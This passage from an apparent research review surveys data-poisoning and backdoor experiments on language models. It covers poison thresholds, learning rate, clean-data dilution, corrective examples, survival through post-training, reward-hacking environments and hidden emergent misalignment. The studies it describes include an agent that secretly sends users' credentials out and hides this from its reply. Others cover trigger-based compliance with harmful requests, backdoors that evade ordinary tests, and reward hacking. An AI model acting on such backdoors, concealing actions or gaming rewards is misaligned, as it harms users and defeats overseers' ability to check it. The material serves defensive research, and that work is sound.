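The number of poisoned examples needed to teach the same behaviour depends on the learning rate. OpenAI's service lets customers scale the learning rate with a multiplier, which Souly and colleagues had set to 2 in the German runs. They then tried values from 1 to 16 on datasets of 1,000 examples, of which up to 180 were poisoned. The attack needed 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success at a multiplier of 1, but 20 were enough at a multiplier of 16.

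This 4.5-fold change is larger than any change that a hundredfold increase in clean data could have caused in the same setting. Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates. A developer could therefore raise the threshold by lowering the learning rate, but the model would also learn more slowly from the clean examples.

Model size has a smaller and less consistent effect. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen 2.5 models to recognise prompts that try to hijack an AI system. The backdoor made them label such prompts harmless after a trigger. With 546 clean examples and 200 updates (more than five passes through the data), the attack needed about 23 poisoned examples to exceed 90% success on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, while 15 were enough on the 7-billion-parameter model.

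The difference was clearest when there were few poisoned examples. Five had no effect on the smaller model in a single run, but on the larger model they gave an average success rate of 26% across three runs, with a range of 3% to 58%.

By contrast, Tan, Huang and Li found no clear effect of model size in *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025). They trained Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters to answer "Sure" after a trigger word, using datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The threshold was about 50 poisoned examples for both models and similar for GPT-3.5. Neither study found that a larger model needed more poison.

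### A hidden command in a software agent

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, planted a more complicated behaviour than the simple changes to a model's writing described so far. Their model is an agent that carries out software tasks by issuing commands. When the date in its instructions falls in 2026, the agent adds a command that sends the user's credentials to an outside server and does not mention this in its reply. The clean conversations have earlier dates and contain no such command.

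Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, 161 times. They varied the number of poisoned conversations from 25 to 3,181 and, separately, the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. Each run made two passes through its data. They counted the backdoor as installed if the agent issued the hidden command on at least 90% of triggered requests.

The backdoor was never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations, whatever the amount of clean data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The failures included runs in which nearly half the data was poisoned. Grouping the same runs by share gives a less orderly result:

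| Poisoned share of the data | Runs | Runs that installed the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 18 | 0 |
| 15–25% | 29 | 2 (7%) |
| 25–35% | 48 | 22 (46%) |
| 35–45% | 17 | 6 (35%) |
| 45–55% | 25 | 12 (48%) |
| 55–65% | 20 | 17 (85%) |
| 65–100% | 4 | 4 (100%) |

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the success rate has no steady trend with the share of poisoned examples, because it drops from 46% to 35% in the middle of the table. This argument is weak, because with 48 and 17 runs a drop of that size could easily be due to chance, and the success rate rises from zero to 100% over the whole table.

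A success rate that rises with the poisoned share is also consistent with a rule based on count. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, while the amount of poisoned data varied more than a hundredfold, so most runs with a high share also had a high count. Better evidence comes from runs where the two rules predict different results. Runs with a poisoned share of nearly 50% but fewer than 750 poisoned conversations failed, while 22 of the 48 runs with a share of 25% to 35% succeeded. If only the share mattered, the runs with the higher share should have succeeded at least as often.

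The fourfold range is wide enough to rule out that the number of poisoned conversations needed grows in proportion to the clean data, but a milder effect of dilution could easily go unnoticed, especially since the results depended heavily on the random seed. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean conversations, four runs that differed only in their seed had success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Only two of the four met the 90% criterion for installing the backdoor, even though 2,000 is twice the number of poisoned conversations at which success became common. The threshold is therefore a broad range in which the outcome depends on chance.

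### Clean data kept the behaviour behind its trigger

Adding clean conversations did make the agent much less likely to misbehave without the trigger. Among the models with an installed backdoor, those trained on 795 clean conversations typically issued the hidden command on 94% of requests without the trigger, compared with 0.3% for those trained on 3,181.

The balance between clean and poisoned data seems to affect whether a backdoor stays confined to its trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues called a backdoor confined if the agent issued the command on at most 2% of untriggered requests. By this measure, 31 of 36 installed backdoors were confined when there were at least as many clean conversations as poisoned ones, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned conversations were in the majority. This is probably because the clean conversations teach the agent what to do on other dates, and with too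 few of them it learns to issue the command regardless of the date.

A developer who tests only ordinary requests would see the unwanted behaviour fall from 94% to 0.3% as clean data is added, and could wrongly conclude that dilution had worked. On requests with the trigger, the same models would still issue the hidden command at least 90% of the time.

Some poisoned behaviours have no trigger to confine them to particular inputs. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that when fine-tuning gave a model a general liking for some subject, the effect varied with the share of poisoned examples rather than their number.

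### Tens, hundreds or a thousand

The thresholds in these experiments range from a few dozen to a thousand examples. The table also includes the pretraining result and one from Clarke and colleagues, whose backdoor grew stronger as they added clean data but still required a minimum amount of poisoned data.

| Experiment | Behaviour after the trigger | Poisoned examples needed | Passes | Exposures |
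|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, Llama | Complies with harmful requests | 30 to 34 for 80% success, by the fitted formula | 1 | 30 to 34 |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Answers in German | 50 to 90 for 80% success | 1 | 50 to 90 |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Writes gibberish | 250 worked, 100 did not | 1 | 250 |
| Clarke and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Answers in German | About 500 | 10 | About 5,000 |
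| Pallakonda and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Runs a hidden command | Common from about 1,000, for 90% success | 2 | About 2,000 |

The thresholds are based on different standards of success, but that probably doesn't explain most of the gap. For Llama, the formula gives 17 to 20 poisoned examples for 50% success and 30 to 34 for 80%, less than a twofold difference. Counting exposures instead of examples widens the gap, because the experiments with the highest thresholds used their examples more than once.

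Clarke and colleagues and Souly and colleagues both trained models to answer in German after a trigger, but their poisoned examples differed in how plainly they showed this behaviour. Every poisoned example in Souly and colleagues' GPT-3.5 runs contained a German answer. Clarke and colleagues used only lists of numbers, written by a copy of the model instructed to speak German, so each example carried at most a faint trace of the behaviour. Their model needed about 500 examples, each used ten times, while GPT-3.5 needed 50 to 90, each used once. The models and training methods also differed, so the form of the examples may not account for the whole gap. Clarke and colleagues found that another model, Gemma-3-4b, needed a few thousand examples.

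The hidden command is also harder to learn because the agent has to issue a specific extra command alongside the one the user wanted, then leave the extra command out of its reply. The trigger is less distinctive than an odd phrase, because every conversation contains a date and the agent must tell 2026 from other years. Both the behaviour and the trigger would plausibly raise the number of examples needed, but Pallakonda and colleagues tested only one of each, so their results don't show how much either contributes.

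Having many poisoned examples in each batch may also account for some of the difference. The German runs on GPT-3.5 made one update per example, so 50 to 90 poisoned examples meant 50 to 90 updates on poisoned data. Pallakonda and colleagues used batches of 32, and in their runs near the threshold, a quarter to more than half of the conversations were poisoned. A run with 1,000 poisoned conversations made only about 110 to 260 updates, depending on the amount of clean data, and nearly all of them included poisoned conversations. The two thresholds are therefore much closer when measured in updates than in poisoned examples.

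But the number of updates cannot be the whole explanation. Adding clean conversations spread the same poisoned ones over more updates, yet no run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations succeeded, even with the most clean data.

No experiment changed the behaviour while keeping the model, learning rate, batch size and number of passes the same, so it is unclear how much each factor affects the threshold. A threshold measured for one behaviour and training method is therefore a poor guide to the threshold for another. Fifty poisoned examples, each used once, would be more than enough for the backdoor in Llama, borderline for the one in GPT-3.5, and far too few for the hidden command.

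## Clean training after the poisoned data

In most of the experiments so far, training mixed clean and poisoned examples until the end. Clean data that comes after the last poisoned example can weaken the backdoor much more, because no further poisoned examples reinforce it.

### The same data in a different order

Souly and colleagues reordered the data in their Llama experiment, in which a trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests. They put all the poisoned examples and the matching refusals first, followed by the harmless instructions. After 100,000 examples, the attack success rate had fallen to nearly zero, regardless of the number of poisoned examples. When they shuffled the data, the same quantity of harmless instructions made hardly any difference. The number and proportion of poisoned examples can be the same in both arrangements, so the different results can't be attributed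 to either quantity.

A plausible explanation is that unrelated training weakens a backdoor slowly, and that in shuffled data the model sees the next poisoned example before the backdoor has weakened much. With 50 poisoned examples scattered through 100,000, the model sees about 2,000 other examples between poisoned ones, and about as many after the last. With the poisoned examples at the start, it sees 99,900 harmless instructions afterwards.

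The backdoor faded more slowly in Pythia. Souly and colleagues took models that switched to German almost every time they saw the trigger, and continued pretraining them on clean text for at least 1,700 batches. The attack success rate fell gradually, and its speed of decline depended on how the poison had been spread over the earlier batches. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 batches. Because they compared only three arrangements, they draw no conclusion about which produces the longest-lasting backdoor.

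In a further run, a late Pythia checkpoint trained on five completely poisoned batches and then 995 clean ones, about 2 billion tokens. Attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches, so each tenfold increase in clean training lowered it by about the same amount. The backdoor still partly worked at the end. The model quickly stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger, which would make the remaining backdoor harder to discover by accident.

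Because of this slow fading, the pretraining result may not hold for much larger training sets. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch, 250 poisoned documents were spread among 260 billion tokens, about 1 billion tokens apart, and the backdoor still formed. In a training set of 10.6 trillion tokens, such as Mellum2's, the same number of documents would be about 42 billion tokens apart. A backdoor might fade substantially over a gap that long, and the number of documents needed would then start to rise with the amount of clean data, but nobody has tested this.

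Clean data that comes before the poison can also matter. In Llama, 20 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor when they came first but not when they came last, although 100 or more worked very well at the end. Fewer poisoned examples were needed at the end of a 1,000-example run than at the end of a 10,000-example run. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation, but they suggest that the harmless fine-tuning changes the model in a way that makes the planted behaviour harder to learn. However, they elsewhere describe poison at the start as mostly ineffective, so the 20 early examples may have left only a weak backdoor. In Pythia, by contrast, the amount of earlier clean text made no difference.

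### Examples that contradict the backdoor

A small number of clean examples can greatly weaken a backdoor if they contradict the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues started with two GPT-3.5 models that had the German backdoor, one trained on 90 poisoned examples out of 10,000 and the other on 180. They then fine-tuned both on German questions with English answers. Attack success fell sharply with 50 to 100 of these clean examples, and with at least 100 it was below 30%, though not zero. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought it close to zero.

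Dilution cannot explain the effect of the corrective examples. Adding 100 of them to a dataset with 90 poisoned examples out of 10,000 lowers the poisoned share from 0.90% to 0.89%. Adding 90,000 ordinary examples instead lowers it to 0.09%, yet 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed over 80% of the time in a dataset of that size. However, the corrective examples came after the poisoned ones, so this comparison does not separate the effect of their content from the effect of their position in training.

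Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues made that separation in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026). They also ran the direct test missing from the pretraining experiments by training on documents where normal text follows the trigger. They trained six models, each containing several backdoors, for another 20 batches of 1,024 sequences. In a control run, all of the roughly 20,500 sequences were ordinary web text, and the backdoors remained intact. In the other runs, about 205 of the sequences contained one of the triggers followed by a normal continuation, which was enough to suppress that trigger's backdoor.

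Teaching a model to ignore one trigger sometimes made it ignore others. Teaching Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the trigger that switched it to German also stopped another trigger from switching it to French, but teaching it to ignore a trigger that produced a fixed sentence barely affected the switch to French. Most of the triggers were phrases of three unusual words, so the model may partly have learned to ignore such phrases.

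A calculation helps to explain why a few corrective examples can outweigh thousands of unrelated ones. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse how one clean update affects a backdoor. Let L be the model's loss on the planted behaviour, which is low when the backdoor is strong. For a small update,

new L ≈ old L − η (g_b · g_c),

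where η is the learning rate, g_b is the gradient of the backdoor's loss and g_c is the gradient of the loss on the clean data. A gradient gives the rate at which a loss changes with each parameter. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative, so the clean update raises the backdoor's loss and weakens it.

Dilution adds more updates on unrelated text, for which the product is probably close to zero, so even thousands of them may have little total effect. Correction adds some updates on documents in which normal text follows the trigger. The product for these should be strongly negative, because the document and the poisoned example require different continuations of the same input.

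### Correcting a behaviour without a trigger

Corrective examples need not match the flawed ones exactly. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on equal amounts of bad medical advice and harmless chat. Training on narrow harmful data can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Here, 28.5% of the model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned. Epifano then trained it for another 107 updates on one of three sets of equal size:

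| Further training data | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| Correct answers to the same medical questions | 2.4% |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% |
| General chat | 14.9% |

Later training on unrelated general chat roughly halved the problem. Training on correct medical answers reduced it much more, whether or not the questions had appeared in the bad data.

Epifano also compared deleting bad examples with correcting them before training. Deleting half of the bad medical answers reduced the misalignment rate only from 28.5% to 26.3%, while replacing the same half with correct answers reduced it to 14.1%. Deletion may have had a smaller effect partly because the training run's length stayed fixed. The remaining examples were repeated more often, so deleting half of the bad ones reduced exposures to them by only about a third.

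The same comparison on demonstrations of reward hacking gave a similar result. A model trained on 605 of them scored 63.5 out of 100 for hacking on new tasks, compared with 20.9 for the original model. Deleting 151 demonstrations left the score almost unchanged, but replacing the same 151 with honest attempts lowered it by 21 points. The model learned by imitation, so the experiment does not show what reinforcement learning would do.

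A model that rarely misbehaves in tests after clean training may still have the bad behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could appear well behaved on standard questions but still give misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the coding data, for instance when it asked for the answer as a Python string. Epifano did not test for this hidden misalignment, so some may have remained after the corrections.

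### A backdoor that survives post-training

Hu and colleagues tested whether their backdoor, which makes an agent run an attacker's command, survives the whole process of turning a pretrained model into an agent. In the main runs, they poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for three models with the Qwen3 architecture.

All of the post-training was clean. The first stage was five passes through about 144,000 fine-tuning examples, a mixture of terminal commands, general instructions and safe replies. The second stage used 9,369 pairs of answers about safety for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better answer in each pair. The last stage was GRPO on 200 terminal tasks, each used ten times.

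The researchers gave each model 32 attempts at each of about 1,000 test prompts containing the trigger. Pass@32 is the percentage of prompts on which at least one attempt produced the command, and Pass@1 is the percentage of all attempts that did. The table gives Pass@32 for the most effective setting, with Pass@1 in brackets. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After GRPO |
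|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.0% (0.3%) | 14.2% (0.7%) | 15.4% (0.8%) | 13.1% (0.7%) |
| 1.7 billion | 2.9% (0.1%) | 55.9% (14.1%) | 56.0% (13.6%) | 51.9% (10.9%) |
| 4 billion | 30.2% (3.8%) | 92.0% (48.7%) | 91.3% (48.3%) | 92.7% (50.9%) |

Pass@32 is relevant when an attacker needs to succeed only once, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. The 1.7-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on more than half of the prompts, but only about one in nine of its attempts succeeded. Its Pass@32 after GRPO also varied greatly between training runs, from 24.4% to 83.5%. The largest model was more consistent, ranging from 87.9% to 96.7%.

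The models learned the format of the test prompts only during fine-tuning, so the rise after that stage does not mean that clean examples strengthened the backdoor. The figures therefore do not measure how much of the backdoor was removed by fine-tuning, but they show that the two later stages removed very little of it.

Zhan and colleagues could measure how much the backdoor weakened during fine-tuning because they started with models that already worked as agents. Their backdoor makes a software agent upload the user's credentials, and it initially succeeded on every triggered prompt. After 3,000 updates on clean software tasks, the success rate had fallen to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. After 150 steps of GRPO on other clean tasks, it was 7%, 20% and 8%. In a second test, with the trigger earlier in the conversation, the largest model's rate rose from 6%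 to 12%, but the test used 100 prompts, so the rise could be due to chance.

The two stages differed in length as well as method, so they do not prove that reinforcement learning removes backdoors less effectively than fine-tuning. But there is good reason to expect reinforcement learning to change the backdoor little, because it adjusts the probability of what a model does in its rollouts. In the researchers' tests, the model never produced the malicious command without the trigger, so rollouts on clean tasks would have contained almost nothing to penalise.

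### Does a near-constant count hold for harder behaviours?

Hu and colleagues also trained models with less poisoned data, using the less effective of their two triggers for most of these runs. Each row of the table shows a single run, measured after GRPO.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0% | 0% |
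| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% | Below 0.01% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% | 2.24% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |

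Among the three runs with 50,000 poisoned documents, the middle-sized model had by far the highest success rate. Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the training data explains this alone. The rates should have been similar if only the number mattered, and should have fallen as model size increased if only the share mattered.

Another comparison suggests that chance has a large effect. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens with about 500,000 poisoned documents, Pass@32 averaged 4.0% over three runs and never exceeded 9.4%. The run in the table had a tenth as many poisoned documents, at a quarter of the proportion, but its Pass@32 reached 20.8%. More poisoned documents are very unlikely to protect a model, so the difference probably comes from the random seed or the longer clean training.

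These runs therefore don't show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as clean data grows, though that number is well above 250. A proper test would keep the model size and number of poisoned documents fixed, vary the amount of clean text, and repeat each setting several times.

Simpler behaviours can survive with less poison. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) cites Zhang, Rando and colleagues' finding that a gibberish backdoor persisted through post-training at a poisoning rate of 0.001%. But Souly and colleagues note that, in the same line of work, backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests mostly did not persist. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, so it contradicts compliance much more directly than it contradicts gibberish.

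### Flawed environments found during a run

In reinforcement learning, a flawed environment that developers repair early in the run resembles poisoned data at the start of training. Suppose a model makes four passes through 10,000 environments, 50 of them exploitable. If the developers repair all 50 after the first pass, the model encounters the flaws 50 times, then makes 30,000 visits in which the exploits earn no reward. If nobody finds the flaws, the model encounters them 200 times, about once every 200 visits, and the faulty graders keep rewarding hacks until training ends.

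Later clean training is most likely to undo a reward hack if the model still tries it in some rollouts but not all. Suppose that in a repaired environment six of eight rollouts try the old hack and earn 0, while two do the task and earn 1. GRPO gives each hacking rollout an advantage of about −0.58, which makes the hack less likely. If all eight try the hack, they all earn 0 and the model learns nothing from that group. If none try it, training can't discourage it directly, and the model may still use it on other tasks where it could work.

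Repairing an exploitable environment may be better than deleting it, because the model is likely to try the hack in the repaired environment and fail. Epifano's comparison of correction and deletion also suggests that correction is better, although it concerns imitation.

*Avalon-M1*'s developers used the model's rollouts to find flawed environments during the run. One public set of coding tasks revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left reference solutions on a branch of the repository. By the time developers find such a leak in a rollout, the model may already have earned reward from it.

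*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent these exposures. Its developers had an agent search the environments for exploits and patched them until it found no more. They also turned hacks from earlier experiments into training examples for a stage before reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), removing examples of hacking from the fine-tuning data kept hacking close to zero throughout later reinforcement learning. When the examples stayed in, penalising detected hacks during reinforcement learning let genuine performance recover.

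These remedies depend on recognising the hack. Developers cannot repair 50 exploitable environments that they have not found, so those most resemble poison mixed throughout the data. Developers could still put their most carefully checked environments last, so that the final part of the run contains fewer undiscovered flaws. The Llama results suggest that this order might help, but they come from a model trained to imitate text.

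## Results that depend on the share of poisoned data

Clean data does little to weaken a backdoor, probably because it rarely contains the trigger. Other kinds of damage appear on ordinary inputs, where clean data directly counteracts the poison, so the share of poisoned data may matter more than the number of poisoned examples.

### Damage to overall quality

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much data poisoning harms a language model's performance on ordinary text. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text with poisoned conversations inserted. These conversations contained a trigger followed by either random characters or French text. They tested the models on clean text without the trigger, so the results show the side effects of the poison, not how well the backdoor worked.

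Their measure, Δ, is the relative rise in perplexity. If a model trained on clean data has a perplexity of 20 and its poisoned counterpart has 21, Δ is 0.05. With ε for the poisoned share of the tokens, the results roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C · ε^a.

Dilution helps more when the exponent a is larger. Cutting the poisoned share tenfold divides the damage by 10^a, which is 100 if a is 2 but only about 4 if a is 0.6.

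Halder and colleagues compared models after the same number of training tokens, so when the share of poisoned data fell, the number of poisoned examples fell too. Their argument that the share matters therefore comes from their theory, because the comparison can't separate the two effects.

### Why the exponent should be 2

Consider a model with a single parameter θ. Suppose its loss on clean data is θ², which is lowest at 0, and its loss on poisoned data is (θ − 1)², which is lowest at 1. Training on the mixture minimises

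(1 − ε)θ² + ε(θ − 1)²,

which is lowest at θ = ε. The poison has moved the parameter by ε, so the loss on clean data has risen from 0 to ε². With 10% poison the rise is 0.01, and with 1% it is 0.0001. The number of examples does not appear in the calculation, so the share rule holds here.

Halder and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in much more complicated models, provided that a power series can describe the loss near its minimum and the clean data has a well-defined best solution. A small amount of poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε. Because the clean loss has zero slope at its minimum, a small move barely raises it, and the damage grows with the square of the distance.

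Any exponent that is not a whole number therefore needs another explanation. Halder and colleagues propose heavy-tailed data, in which rare examples have extreme values and carry much of the useful information. They analyze a linear regression in which the probability of a value above t is t^(−q), so a smaller q makes extreme values more common. The learner caps every value at a threshold τ. Lowering τ limits the influence of each poisoned example but also discards useful information from the rare clean ones, so the best τ depends on how much poison there is.

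When the learner has only a few clean examples for each feature of the data, the damage is roughly

K · τ^(−q) + C · ε · τ²,

where K and C are constants. The best cap makes the two terms similar in size, and the damage is then proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)). With plentiful data it is proportional to ε^(2−2/q) instead. The table uses q = 3 for the heavy-tailed cases.

| Case | Exponent | Effect of a tenfold lower share |
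|---|---|---|
| Smooth model | 2 | 100 times less damage |
| Heavy tails, plentiful data | 1.33 | About 22 times less |
| Heavy tails, scarce data | 0.6 | About 4 times less |

When data is scarce, one poisoned example can spoil a feature completely because there are too few clean examples to outweigh it. Less poison then spoils fewer features, but each spoiled feature is still badly wrong. When data is plentiful, every feature has many clean examples and some poisoned ones, so less poison reduces the error on every feature.

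The exponent of 0.6 probably understates how much dilution helps a developer who adds clean data to the same model. It applies when the ratio of features to examples stays fixed as the poisoned share falls, as it does when clean examples replace poisoned ones. Adding clean examples lowers that ratio, which moves the model towards the regime where dilution works better.

### How well the theory fits language models

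The link between this regression and real language models is much weaker. Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time acts like the cap, because a model learns some things so slowly that it never finishes learning them. In their experiments, the exponent started near 1, then fell during training in smaller models and rose in larger ones.

Halder and colleagues' explanation for the fall is not convincing. For a fixed training time, their formula for the damage adds terms proportional to ε and a term proportional to ε². If these are all positive, the exponent must lie between 1 and 2. The theory gives other values only if training time grows as the share of poison falls, but the models compared at each checkpoint were trained for the same time. They acknowledge that they assume a suitable training time, and that the connection to language models has yet to be established.

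They also used larger shares of poison than most studies of backdoors, so the power law may not hold for very small shares. In the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents created a backdoor at a share of 0.00016%. If the power law did hold there, even an exponent of 0.6 would make the damage about 190 times smaller than at 1%. A model could therefore have a working backdoor and almost no loss of general quality.

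### Clean data that creates a backdoor

The German backdoor that Clarke and colleagues studied contradicts both the share rule and the count rule. The poisoned examples were number lists that Qwen3-8B wrote when instructed to use German, all for a user called Michael. The clean examples were lists that the same model wrote without that instruction, for users with other names or no name.

The lists contain traces of the habit that a copy of the model can pick up, but no German words. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned copies on various mixtures, usually for ten passes, and asked them ordinary questions such as "Tell me a short story." The table gives the percentage of answers in German when the question included Michael's name.

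| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Poisoned share | German answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 4.8% | 72.0% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 100% | At most 4.0% |
| 9,000 | 21,000 | 30% | 58.7% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.5% | 18.0% |
| 400 | 100,000 | 0.4% | 0% |

Adding clean data to 5,000 poisoned examples raised the rate of German answers from 0% to 72%, although under the count rule it should have made no difference. Models trained only on poisoned data hardly ever answered in German, although under the share rule they should have shown the strongest effect. In datasets of 30,000 examples, the rate rose from 0% with no poison to a peak at 30% poison, then fell back to 0% at 100% poison. A second set of runs showed the same rise and fall, but the rate was only 36.7% at 30% poison and peaked at 35% poison.

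Adding clean data also lengthened training, but the extra training does not explain the result. When the researchers trained on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone for as many updates as they used for the largest mixture, the model still never answered in German.

Repeating the same examples was not necessary either. Three models trained on 50,000 different poisoned examples and a million clean ones, going through each example once, answered in German 84% of the time on average. The result was similar with 5,000 poisoned examples used ten times each, which gives the same number of exposures.

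### Why contrast matters

Clarke and colleagues attribute the effect to an ambiguity in the poisoned data. Every poisoned example has the model continue a list of numbers for Michael, so these examples alone do not establish whether German goes with the task or the name. The researchers suggest that training links German mainly to the task, because it is a much stronger feature than a name. The model therefore answers ordinary questions, which involve no list, in English. The clean examples contain the same task without the trace of German, so only the name consistently goes with German.

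They put this into a simple regression. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the fraction of the behaviour that the model links to the name is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constant a is small because the task is easy to learn from, and c is large because the name is a weak feature. Here a and q are unrelated to the symbols in the power law. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, but adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

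Further experiments fit this account. When the researchers removed the names from all the examples, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings. When they replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the rate of German answers was also 0%. Replacing half the clean lists lowered the rate from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on where the answers came from.

The model's internal activity also changed as expected. Training on 100,000 poisoned examples alone shifted this activity slightly towards German, whether or not the prompt mentioned Michael. Training on 5,000 of those examples and 100,000 clean ones made the shift about six times as large on prompts with the name and almost eliminated it on prompts without the name.

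However, the regression is incomplete. It predicts that a model can't learn the backdoor from poisoned examples alone, but Gemma-3-4b, a smaller model from Google, learned it from about 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data. It also predicts that adding clean data never weakens the backdoor, but with only 500 poisoned examples, increasing the clean examples from 25,000 to 200,000 lowered the highest rates in two runs from 10% and 24% to 0% and 2%. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest rates stayed between 42% and 62% even with 400,000 clean examples. As in the fine-tuned Llama, adding clean data weakened the backdoor only when the amount of poison was close to the minimum.

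This minimum also depended on the batch size. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, models trained with batches of 16 to 64 gave no German answers, while those trained with batches of 256 gave some in all three runs. The backdoor appeared once batches were large enough to hold roughly one poisoned example on average. Smaller batches spread the same poisoned examples over more updates, so these results suggest that more updates on poisoned data don't always help an attacker.

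### Beyond hidden traces in numbers

Clarke and colleagues found the same effect with poison that is plainly visible. They trained Qwen3-8B to use obsolete 19th-century bird names when the request came from Michael. With 600 such examples, at most 10% of its answers to Michael on other subjects seemed to come from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 examples of current bird names for other users raised this to 71.9%. These rates are probably too high, because the language model that judged the answers was lenient. A human rater checked 220 answers that the judge had counted as 19th-century, from runs with the other trained model, and found a coherent 19th-century character in only 55.5%.

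Another experiment paired each demonstration of reward hacking with an inoculation prompt, an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model will not show it without the instruction. The clean examples were honest answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt. All the datasets had 970 examples, so training length did not vary.

After training on hacking demonstrations alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned when the inoculation prompt was present, compared with 4.3% before training. With 20% hacking demonstrations and 80% clean examples, the rate was 15.7% with the inoculation prompt but stayed at 4.5% with the ordinary prompt. The clean examples mattered here too, since the rate was 6.0% when mathematics problems replaced them. The model was again trained by imitation, not by reinforcement learning.

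Clean data can probably create a backdoor only when the poison is too weak to teach it alone. But the refusals in the Llama experiments' datasets were the kind of clean example that helps a model link the backdoor behavior to the trigger, so adding more of them might have strengthened the backdoor instead of weakening it.

### Misbehaviour that disappears from ordinary tests

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether mixing in good data prevents emergent misalignment, the spread of misbehaviour from narrow harmful data to unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on sets of recipes, of which 10%, 20% or 30% were harmful. Every fish or seafood recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and every other recipe was safe. They then asked the models general questions with and without a reference to the sea.

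After training on 20% harmful recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were when a user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who supervised the work, gave the example of the model suggesting freelancing to someone who wanted money quickly, but stealing cargo from ships when the question mentioned the maritime industry.

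The separation was less clear in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even with 10% harmful recipes. In both models, misaligned answers became more common as the share of harmful recipes rose.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They tested the models on general questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

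| Insecure code in the data | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% misaligned | 31.2% misaligned |
| 90% | 25.0% misaligned | 43.3% misaligned |

Without the formatting instruction, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture up to 90% insecure code. In an earlier study, GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions about 20% of the time.

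Dilution can hardly explain such a large improvement from replacing a tenth of the data. Even if damage grew with the square of the share, lowering the share from 100% to 90% would reduce the damage by only 19%. More likely, the model learned from the conversations to behave well outside coding contexts. Dubiński and colleagues similarly propose that models learn both a general tendency and a context-specific one from harmful data, and that clean data mainly removes the general one.

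Some odd results are not visible in the totals. For one question, which offers to grant the model a wish, GPT-4o's misaligned answers in the Python format were most common at an intermediate share of insecure code and less common at higher shares. Six training runs at each of three shares confirmed that this pattern was unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers report their results only by share and did not separately test the effect of the number of insecure examples.

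### A test with a fixed number of bad examples

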